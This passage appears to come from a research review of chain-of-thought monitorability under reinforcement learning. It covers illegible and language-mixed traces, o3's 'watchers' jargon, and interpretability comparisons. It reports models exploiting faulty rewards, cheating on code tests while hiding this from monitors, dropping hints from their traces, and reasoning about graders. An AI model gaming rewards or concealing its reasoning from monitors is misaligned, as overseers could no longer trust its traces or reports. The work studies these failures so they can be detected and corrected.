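In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong ones. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. In another experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. It learned to rely on the hints but seldom mentioned them. Changing the hint in the prompt came to affect its answers more than changing it in the trace. Xiong's experiments linked more attention to the prompt with better scores, but this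 model seldom mentioned the hint even as it relied more on the prompt.

The two studies differ in their models and tests, and Xiong's team also saw monitorability fall late in mathematics training. The early gain therefore occurs in some settings, but developers can't count on it happening or lasting.

### Answers that don't need their traces

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured dependence directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. Before this training, the model could follow instructions but had not been through RLVR.

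Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded p_k, the probability of its original answer after k tokens. They then compared each p_k with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 both before writing anything and at the end, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first nine tenths of the trace and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.33, using natural logarithms.

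The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace is enough to work out an answer. The team deleted the answer from the trace, then asked a second model to solve the puzzle, first from the trace alone and then from the trace and the question together. SR is the share of cases in which the two results agree. A real monitor can usually see the question too, so a low SR may overstate how hard the monitor's task is.

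Although RLVR improved accuracy, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, meaning that cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the model's traces shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate grids, even as it got more answers right. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

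Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this copy did about 5 percentage points better on average than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, it did 18 points worse.

This looks more like sharpening than like inventing an opaque way to reason. The starting model could already answer some puzzles directly, and rewarding correct answers strengthened whatever worked. Tasks with high CIR or SR at the start of training also tended to have it at the end. But the remaining traces were of little use for oversight because they poorly reflected how the model reached its answers. After sharpening, a model can still write in English while its answers depend less on what it writes.

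A small amount of teaching before RLVR made a large difference. The team chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and used a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write worked explanations. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the explanations, without showing it the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before.

| Explanations imitated first | Final CIR | Final SR |
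|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% with no explanations to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more of them. The same reward therefore led to quite different traces depending on how the model reasoned when training began. For overseers, the model's condition just before reinforcement learning may matter more than its condition straight after pretraining.

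### Strange text around a readable core

A trace can also become hard to read. In January 2026, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* described attempts to cause this deliberately in order to study it. The team used mathematics problems to train models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both of which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Raising the sampling temperature, a number that divides the network's token scores before the softmax, worked best. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 10 below the top-scoring token is about 22,000 times less likely to be sampled. At 1.5, it is only about 800 times less likely. The model therefore writes many more odd tokens during training, and if it still gets the answer right, the update reinforces the odd tokens along with the useful ones.

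Trained at a temperature of 1.5 with an added reward for variety, the small model learned to solve school word problems, but its traces also contained fragments of computer code and foreign scripts. In one problem, about how many weeks of babysitting would pay for a phone, it correctly subtracted the trade-in value from the price and divided by the weekly earnings, writing these steps in plain English between stretches of nonsense. The same odd tokens appeared in separate training runs. In longer runs on harder problems, some of the nonsense persisted even when the team lowered the temperature to 1.

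The team also reversed the usual KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from its starting point. The model often kept its reasoning intact and added hundreds of meaningless characters at the end, which is an easy way to increase the divergence. With a low sampling temperature, its output often stayed readable throughout.

The model did not develop a useful shorthand when its reasoning length was limited. When the team asked for about 10 tokens in some prompts and 500 in others, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 270 tokens when asked for 10 and lost little accuracy. In a longer run with a limit of 50, it learned to write exactly 50 tokens but mostly stopped doing useful work in them.

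In these experiments, a person could skip the nonsense and follow the rest. But the team did not rigorously test whether the nonsense helped. They suggested training one fresh model on the original traces and another on the same traces with the nonsense removed, then comparing the two. One commenter expected models to eventually start using the nonsense because it is there. Another reported that a Qwen3 model trained to forecast events drifted into gibberish when a length target forced it to write more than was useful.

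*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* directly rewarded a small model for unreadable reasoning, but in about 4,000 training steps the model never discovered reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. These negative results come from small models and short runs. Strange text in released models, which the next section covers, is a better test of what happens at scale.

### What predicts damage

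Developers sometimes score the reasoning trace as well as the answer, for instance by penalizing length or suspicious content. Whether this harms monitoring depends largely on whether the model can earn both rewards while writing down what it is doing. A reward for complete sentences does no harm, because the model can still describe its cheating in complete sentences. A reward for correct intermediate steps may even help, since those steps also lead to correct answers. But if cheating is the easiest way to pass the tests and mentioning it is penalized, the model earns the most reward by cheating without saying so. This is why penalizing bad reasoning can hide it, as researchers found in 2025.

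A model trained with a length penalty can start by harmlessly cutting repetition, but once no padding is left, it has to drop steps that a monitor might need. Developers can ask before a run whether their rewards conflict in this way.

Training can make a model's reasoning trace less informative even when the reward is based only on the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces as well. And because each answer depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace.

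In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, showed that an ordinary mistake in the reward can be enough. They trained three open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters on three tasks. In each task, one copy earned reward for doing what the prompt asked, and another earned it for something else:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward went to responses that exceeded it.
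- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two responses that people had liked equally, but the faulty reward favored the one from Google's Gemini.
- The prompt asked for correct code, but the faulty reward went to code that passed some of the tests and failed at least one.

The copies trained on faulty rewards exploited them in 87% of their attempts on average. A monitor that read the prompt and the trace flagged only 18% of the exploits. The average score was 0.13 on the measure that Xiong's team used, adapted to compare the two copies. In the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning about how to stay within it. In the code task, some traces shortened to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor helped a little on length and code but not on the comparisons, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written each response.

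These results help explain why hint tests can look so encouraging. A hint is in the prompt, so the model tends to discuss it and the monitor has something specific to look for. Yan and Hewitt gave both copies identical prompts. The models kept discussing the prompt but never mentioned the behavior they had learned from the reward.

The exploits, writing too much and favoring one company, were also easy enough to carry out without planning, so the argument that difficult work must pass through the trace doesn't apply to them. The models didn't need new abilities either. They must already have gone over the word limit sometimes, and training made this routine while the traces stayed in ordinary English. An overseer could be right that training had only sharpened such a model and still miss most of its cheating.

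Monitorability can fall even when the prompt doesn't conflict with the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability fell slightly further, though it rose for one of the three models, whose traces listed so many topics to cover that a monitor could guess the response would be long.

### Training for informative traces

Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably keep traces informative, so several teams have tried to train models to keep them informative. Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the reward. Adding either one tended to improve both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed the update so that only the computation at the trace's own tokens directly adjusted the network's weights. Their 7-billion-parameter model still followed wrong hints about as often, but when it followed one,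 the hint appeared in about 90% of the traces.

Yan and Hewitt had another language model describe what the reward seemed to favor, based on outputs and scores from a faulty run. They repeated the training from the start with that description in half of the prompts, but updated the model as if the description were absent. The model learned to write about the reward without being told about it. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, although the models still cheated in 79% of attempts. The monitor also raised more false alarms about properly trained models, especially on the comparison task.

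Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed a separate stage of training that needs no examples of misbehavior and no monitor. It rewards each trace for carrying information about the output that follows. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and each trace then earns

reward = (1 / length of output) × log(probability of the output after its own trace / average probability of that output after all the traces)

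Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and almost zero after three others. The average across the four traces is about 0.2, so the reward is log(0.8/0.2) = log(4), or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is log(1), or zero. The training concentrates on the less informative traces, so a model can't do well just by improving those that were already informative.

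A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which each trace identifies one output. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model if its outputs after a given trace differ from those the original model would write after the same trace. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one doesn't penalize the model for writing different traces, only for changing what they mean.

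The team first tried to repair models with damaged reasoning traces. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to keep its reasoning short, which lowered its score for readability and completeness on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Repair training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the repair training did not include, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

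They also started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The figures after repair are averages over five runs:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest programs it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

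Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, as it wrote more traces of a kind that already led to working code. It disclosed only some of the cheating that remained. This is a good outcome for a developer, but it shows that a reward meant to make a model more transparent can also change its behavior.

The method also helped models with undamaged traces. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors that read part of a trace became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. The evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces is weaker. Using the test from Du and colleagues, Anwar's team found that the share of traces with a consequential step rose in every comparison. In the shortened model, for example, it rose from 37% to 42%. But the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the traces also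 grew longer.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that monitoring requires a trace to share some information with the output, but a monitor may still fail to extract that information. A trace earns reward only by helping to predict an output that the prompt leaves uncertain. A model that always favors Gemini makes the same choice whatever its trace contains, so it would earn almost nothing for admitting the bias. This limitation matters if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens, because the more training has sharpened a behavior, the less this method can reward the model for disclosing it.

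## Language mixing and illegible text in the reasoning of released models

Small experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce strange text. Released models' reasoning traces also sometimes switch between languages, lapse into unrelated words, or use ordinary words in odd new ways. Training may have moved these models away from human language, but it is also possible that the base model already wrote this way, that the developer taught the model to, or that the computers running it were set up badly.

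### Switching between English and Chinese

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which sometimes combined English and Chinese in one trace. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's mostly Chinese and English training text. When the team trained R1, the more polished successor, they added a second reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

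They added this language reward directly to the reward for the answer. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct and one of them is 10% Chinese. The attempts differ only in their language reward, so the mixed one gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the others about +0.26. If the mixed attempt is instead the only correct one, it gets about +3.9 despite the Chinese. The language reward therefore discourages switching languages mainly on questions the model can answer without switching.

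The team reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, and researchers often cite the drop as a sign that mixing helps models reason. The evidence is thin. It comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1-style traces, not from R1 itself. The reward kept that model's traces consistent in language, whereas they became steadily more mixed during training without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

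Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tried to find out which stage of training causes the mixing. They gave a range of models the same 500 competition problems in Chinese and in English. Switching was rare on the English versions, but not on the Chinese ones:

| Model | Training | Chinese problems with at least one switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% |
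| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Also example answers and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Also RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Also RLVR (later version) | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR straight from the base model | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, including RLVR with the language reward | 27.1% |

The first row shows why mixing can be a case of sharpening. The Qwen base model already switched languages on about one Chinese problem in seven, so anyone who read 50 of its traces on such problems would almost certainly have seen it. A bilingual model can express the next step in either language, and training only has to change how often it uses each. Li and colleagues also followed a small model through RLVR and found that mixing increased as training went on. Among attempts at the same question, those that switched languages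 did better than those that didn't, so the update reinforced something the model already did.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because most of these models also went through other kinds of training, and the researchers call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary. R1-Zero also mixed languages less than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. This may be because the researchers always took the model's most probable next token. A language switch that is usually the second most probable option would never appear in such a test, but would appear often in ordinary sampling.

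### Whether switching helps the model

Many of QwQ-32B-Preview's language switches would look familiar to a bilingual person. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, it used the English word "undefined", which is less ambiguous than the Chinese equivalents and takes one token instead of two. It used English names for theorems, and English phrases such as "wait a minute" before checking its work. It sometimes changed language completely when it was not making progress on a problem, though it often still failed to solve it.

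To test whether switching languages helped, Li and colleagues blocked the model from producing English words while it worked on the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction raised its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance exam. Blocking tokens can itself lower accuracy by forcing a model away from its usual wording, so the 5.6-point drop may overstate the value of mixing languages.

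The team then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help. Using its predictions to block or force switches raised accuracy by about 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on the exam questions, though results varied a lot between runs. Switching seems to help a little in some places, but the model doesn't always switch at the right time.

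*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 15 languages. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with difficulty. One model answered Arabic questions with traces in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. Making models reason in the Latin alphabet about Hindi logic puzzles raised the number of correct answers by 44% to 115%. Reasoning in the question's own script gave the worst results for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. The models were apparently switching towards the languages they had learned best.

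The same study shows that language mixing can increase without reinforcement learning. Three models trained to imitate R1's traces mixed languages more than the models they were built from. The average score for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.07 to 0.23 on the study's measure, where 0 means only one language is used.

Language mixing is a fairly small problem for oversight. A monitor needs to understand every language that appears, and a human reader may need a translation, but a word such as "undefined" keeps its usual meaning in a Chinese sentence.

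### Jose's study of illegible traces

Text that makes no sense in any language would be harder to deal with. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025) reported that such text was common. Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, two Qwen models and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four included DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1. GPT-4o graded each trace in chunks of about 5,000 characters. A score of 1 meant the text was fluent, and a score above 5 meant it was hard to monitor.

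Every reasoning model except the Claude models produced some illegible text, then returned to clear prose for its final answer. In one R1 trace about a reaction of bromobenzene, the early reasoning was easy to follow. Later it included the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D", and near the end it was mostly unrelated words. DeepSeek-V3 almost never produced such text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

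Jose then tested whether the strange text contributed to the model's answers by cutting off QwQ's traces where a chunk first scored 6 or more and making the model answer immediately. Jose reports in an online summary that wrong answers rose by 36%, and in the paper's abstract that accuracy dropped by 53%. The two figures are compatible. If accuracy fell from about 40% with full traces to 19% with shortened ones, that is a relative drop of about 53%, and wrong answers rose from 60% to 81%, a relative increase of about 36%.

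In a second test, Jose checked whether illegible reasoning worked better than plain reasoning by sampling 100 answers from QwQ to each question and comparing how legible the traces were with whether the answers were right. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. A correlation that small explains less than 0.4% of the variation. Jose concluded that the model made some use of the illegible text but hadn't discovered a better way to think.

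Commenters objected that the first test could remove useful reasoning along with the illegible text. Suppose a model works out in its trace that 17 × 6 is 102, writes some nonsense, and then adds 9 to get 111. Cutting the trace where the nonsense starts also removes the addition, so the model will do worse even if the nonsense was useless. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks, which should remove less useful text by accident, and got similar results, but this version still removed everything after the first bad chunk.

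As a better test, one commenter proposed deleting only the nonsense, training the model on the cleaned traces and measuring its performance. The commenter was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose traces were as strange as o3's, partly because even capable models struggle to tell which odd words matter. Jose had wanted to run a similar experiment but never did.

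### The same model on different computers

Anyone can download R1, but most researchers pay a hosting company to run it. Jose had used a company called Targon. In April 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each and the same grader, but used a different company, Novita (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*).

| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
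|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper put the share scoring 7 or more at 29.4%, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the shared data. No Novita trace scored above 5. For the three that scored 5, the grader cited convoluted chemical notation and repetitive explanations but did not mention gibberish.

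The accuracy figures suggest that Novita was the host running the model properly. Both hosts apparently used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone can't explain the difference. If the strange text had been a powerful way of reasoning that Novita's setup suppressed, Novita's version should have done worse. Instead, it gave clearly fewer wrong answers than Targon's, although the difference in fully correct answers could be chance. Of the 60 most illegible Targon traces, 42 led to wrong answers.

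On the questions where Targon's traces were worst, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison somewhat favors Novita because the questions were selected for Targon's poor traces, but the overall figures don't have this bias.

Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims. Jose said the right approach would have been to check how well each host's version performed before trusting its output. Other feedback had shown that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were merely hard to follow.

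Jose still defended the two QwQ tests and thought, though not confidently, that the Qwen results depended less on the host. Jose also argued that illegible reasoning could help a model reach an answer even if legible reasoning would have helped more, and Nostalgebraist accepted that distinction. The rerun showed that R1 did better with legible traces, but it did not test whether R1 would have done even worse by stopping when the gibberish began.

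*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, posted a few days after the rerun, describes a separate attempt to reproduce the R1 results that also ran into trouble. It covers the difficulty of getting open models to produce illegible text and the limits of using a language model as the judge. Its author added in a comment on Jose's post that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might be marking traces down for containing Chinese, even where the Chinese made sense. Some apparent illegibility may therefore have been ordinary language mixing.

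The same researcher gave QwQ complete traces and sampled several answers from each. The more illegible traces led to correct answers more often, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length. QwQ may still use some of the illegible text, but this result doesn't support the idea that illegibility itself helps.

### The recurring words in o3's traces

The best-known odd traces from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, come from OpenAI's own work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A badly configured host therefore can't explain them. They include "disclaim disclaim vantage" and "intangible. Let's craft." A few words recur constantly, among them "overshadow", "illusions", "marinade" and "parted". On GPQA questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in ordinary web text. R1's gibberish on Targon looked more like words drawn almost at random.

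Other words in o3's traces are harder to notice because they make sense in context. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined copies of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, to study how often the model reasoned about who might be grading or watching it. It found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common during training and came to refer more often to graders and overseers outside the scenario the model had been given.

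The model's use of "Redwood" was stranger, because it used the name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for almost anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment. It wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five test scenarios the researchers focused on.

A simple filter can catch "disclaim disclaim vantage" because hardly anyone writes that. "The watchers may check this" is an ordinary English sentence, so a monitor would need to know what the model means by "watchers" and might otherwise take them for characters in the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only after extensive reading by hand, but the words become useful warning signs once people know what they mean. Jose noted that a good monitor could flag a trace for mentioning "watchers" even if the rest of it is impossible to follow.

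### What might explain the odd text

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the language mixing and illegible text. These explanations predict different results from deleting such text from a set of traces and training the model on the rest.

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the odd text and retraining | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Training artifact: unstable training made the model write noise | None | The text varies between developers and has no link with accuracy |
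| Leftover habit: the text is useless now, but training once reinforced it | None after retraining, though deleting it without retraining confuses the model | Earlier copies got some use from it, or it happened to accompany correct answers |
| Compression: the text packs in more meaning than plain language | A lasting loss of accuracy | Odd traces do better than plain traces of the same length |
| Shifted meanings: familiar words have acquired new uses | A loss, unless plain synonyms replace the words | A word's use changes gradually from one saved copy to the next |
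| Side effect of safety training | Little or none | The text is much rarer in copies from before that stage |

Jose thought compression was unlikely because it should have made QwQ's illegible traces more accurate than its legible ones, and because Claude performed at the highest level with legible traces. Jose preferred a version of the leftover-habit explanation, in which the odd tokens contain no reasoning but prompt the model to take the next useful step. On this view, training for legibility should reduce performance only slightly, though it might accidentally teach a model to make its reasoning look good in other ways.

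Caleb Biddulph, who had introduced the idea of "vestigial reasoning", replied that the term meant tokens that are useless to the trained model. Removing them can still hurt performance, because the model is used to seeing them. In Biddulph's example, a model that judged loan applications fell from 99.5% accuracy to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning, a drop Biddulph thought was due to unfamiliarity. Biddulph suggested replacing illegible tokens with dots before retraining, which would test whether the particular words matter. Even meaningless text could help, because a model does some computation each time it writes a token.

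In an informal test, one researcher asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of odd words that it often uses. It counted letters, tried ciphers and looked for hidden phrases in synonyms, then got stuck repeating the string. This is some evidence against the idea that the words are a code the model understands. But a model might reason with words that it can't explain when asked, just as people follow grammatical rules they can't state.

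The best evidence on o3 suggests that the odd language in its reasoning has two separate causes. Researchers who have seen versions of o3 from before its safety training report that loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer then. OpenAI's safety training included imitation of selected reasoning traces, so it is a likely source of the loops, though other changes between the versions could also have contributed. The shifted meanings of "watchers" and "Redwood" were already in the earlier versions, so safety training can't have created them.

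If this account is right, the strangest-looking text is the least important, and the more significant change is a kind of jargon in which existing words take on new meanings. People often develop such jargon at work, and a base model trained on their writing can do the same. Even so, a monitor that interprets these words in their usual sense will misread the trace.

### Why a readable trace is weak evidence about reinforcement learning

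*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, before applying reinforcement learning to R1, the team collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style and trained the model to imitate them. They later removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code from another set of training examples. The reward model that judged whether R1's responses were safe also evaluated the reasoning. R1's traces are therefore very likely easier to read than R1-Zero's.

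Other developers also shape their models' reasoning. Qwen3's developers removed guesswork and incomprehensible text from its starting examples. Moonshot AI penalized long reasoning when it trained the original Kimi K2, and MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the reasoning of several recent Claude models to graders during part of their training. Readers of these traces can't easily tell the effects of all this apart from those of RLVR.

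Researchers who expect reinforcement learning to make traces drift point to this history when shown a readable model. Sceptics object that this makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because no released model could count against it if odd traces are treated as evidence of drift and readable ones only as a sign that the developer must have intervened. They also note that many models from different developers, some more capable than o3, write much more clearly. The safety training that apparently made o3's traces worse complicates both positions, because it shows that training on example traces doesn't always make reasoning easier to read.

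Developers could help resolve this dispute by disclosing what they did to the reasoning at each stage of training and publishing traces from intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI's work on "watchers" is valuable because it follows one model through a known stretch of training.

### Whether a weaker model can follow the reasoning

A trace can be in perfect English and still leave out steps that a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 traces from 12 open models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school entrance exams. They gave two small models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, the opening of a trace and let them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer openings and averaged the small models' accuracy, so a trace scored well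 if its steps helped those models reach the answer.

The most accurate of the 12, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the problems correctly but ranked near the bottom on this measure. Its traces were short and rarely repeated themselves, so they gave a weaker model little information to use. More accurate models tended to score slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.35, but with only 12 models that could easily be chance. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate, came first and DeepSeek-R1 came third, so a highly capable model can still produce reasoning that a weaker model can follow.

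Longer traces generally helped more, but the ranking stayed broadly similar after an adjustment for length. The measure also partly predicted how well a small model could act as a monitor. In one test, Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model secretly insert errors into mathematics traces, then asked the 4-billion-parameter model which traces were wrong. When the monitor flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often correct for models whose traces had been more helpful, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On science questions, no relationship remained after the adjustment for length. The monitor probably lacked the knowledge of chemistry or physics to check the facts, however clearly the trace presented them.

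The study compares finished models rather than one model before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show that RLVR made any of them harder to follow. It does show that fluent traces can be too hard for a cheap monitor to check, a problem that a search for gibberish would miss. A developer who rewards brevity can get such traces even if nothing in them is unlikely under the base model.

### Three tests for a real departure from human text

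Text would show that a model had learned to reason in a way its base model didn't if the text were very unlikely under the base model, the answer depended on it, and no paraphrase in plain language could replace it. Each condition rules out cases that the other two might not. Noise from faulty hosting is unlikely under the base model, but the answer doesn't depend on it. The key step of an ordinary proof is necessary, but the base model might well have written it. A terse private note could meet the first two conditions and still be easy to put into plain English.

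For the first test, researchers can measure how much probability the base model gives to each token of the trace, especially where a strange passage begins. Qwen's language mixing fails this test because its base model already switched languages on many problems. OpenAI hasn't released o3's base model, so only OpenAI can run the test on o3's use of "watchers" or "disclaim".

The second test requires deleting the odd text and retraining, as Jose's commenter proposed. Training another copy with dots in place of that text would show whether the model needed those particular words or only the extra computation.

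In the third test, another model would rewrite the traces in plain language, and the researchers would train on the rewritten versions. Jose cites earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning lowered performance by about 3% to 4%, so a loss of that size wouldn't show that the original text was irreplaceable. "Watchers" would probably turn out to be replaceable, because "graders" or "overseers" should work just as well. But the rewriting model would have to know what the word meant, because an inaccurate paraphrase could make ordinary jargon look untranslatable.

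No released model appears to have gone through all three tests. R1-Zero would be a good first candidate because DeepSeek released both it and its base model, and gave it no example traces to imitate before reinforcement learning. Researchers should run the model themselves or first check that a hosted copy scores as well as expected.

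## Interpretability studies comparing base and trained models

Reasoning traces can't show whether a trained model still works out its answers the way its base model did. Interpretability researchers have compared the two networks directly and tested whether tools fitted to the base model still work on the trained one.

### Directions, probes and features

For each token, every layer of a transformer outputs a list of numbers called activations, usually a few thousand of them. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If harmful and harmless requests tend to produce points in different regions, the direction from the average harmless point to the average harmful one roughly represents harmfulness.

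A linear probe uses a direction to read the model. It computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the request.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs and check whether its behavior changes. A probe can show that information is present in the network, but steering is a better test of whether that information affects behavior.

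A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions, called features. Researchers then read the text on which a feature is active and work out what it seems to represent. A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. It learns one list of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model, so researchers can calculate how specific a feature is to the trained model:

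specificity = size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the trained model.

### Steering a base model towards its successor

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could recreate by steering its base model. They studied nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a series trained by reinforcement learning, and four had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

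The team first used a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features to sort the reasoning model's sentences into kinds of step, then learned a steering direction in the base model for each kind. To solve a problem, both models processed the same text. When they predicted the same next token, the base model generated it. When their predictions differed, the reasoning model's activations determined what kind of step to take, and the team steered the base model towards it. The table shows accuracy on MATH500. The last three rows share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and their small differences in base accuracy come from grading.

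| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
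| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill, 32 billion | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the comparison group, which matches the average for the imitation-trained models and QwQ together. Without QwQ, the average is about 8%.

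Venhoff and colleagues steered only 5% to 12% of tokens in the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. When they chose the kind of reasoning step at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs they checked. Steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base could already perform.

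However, this experiment still relies heavily on the reasoning model, which picks the kind of step at every disagreement. A small network trained on the reasoning model's next-token choices sets the strength of the steering. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach may be a large part of being good at mathematics. Steering also recovered less of the gap on MATH500 for the two larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models than for the two smaller ones, though it recovered 94% for the largest on easier school word problems. The rest of the gap could come from new mechanisms, or from behavior that a dozen or so directions can't express.

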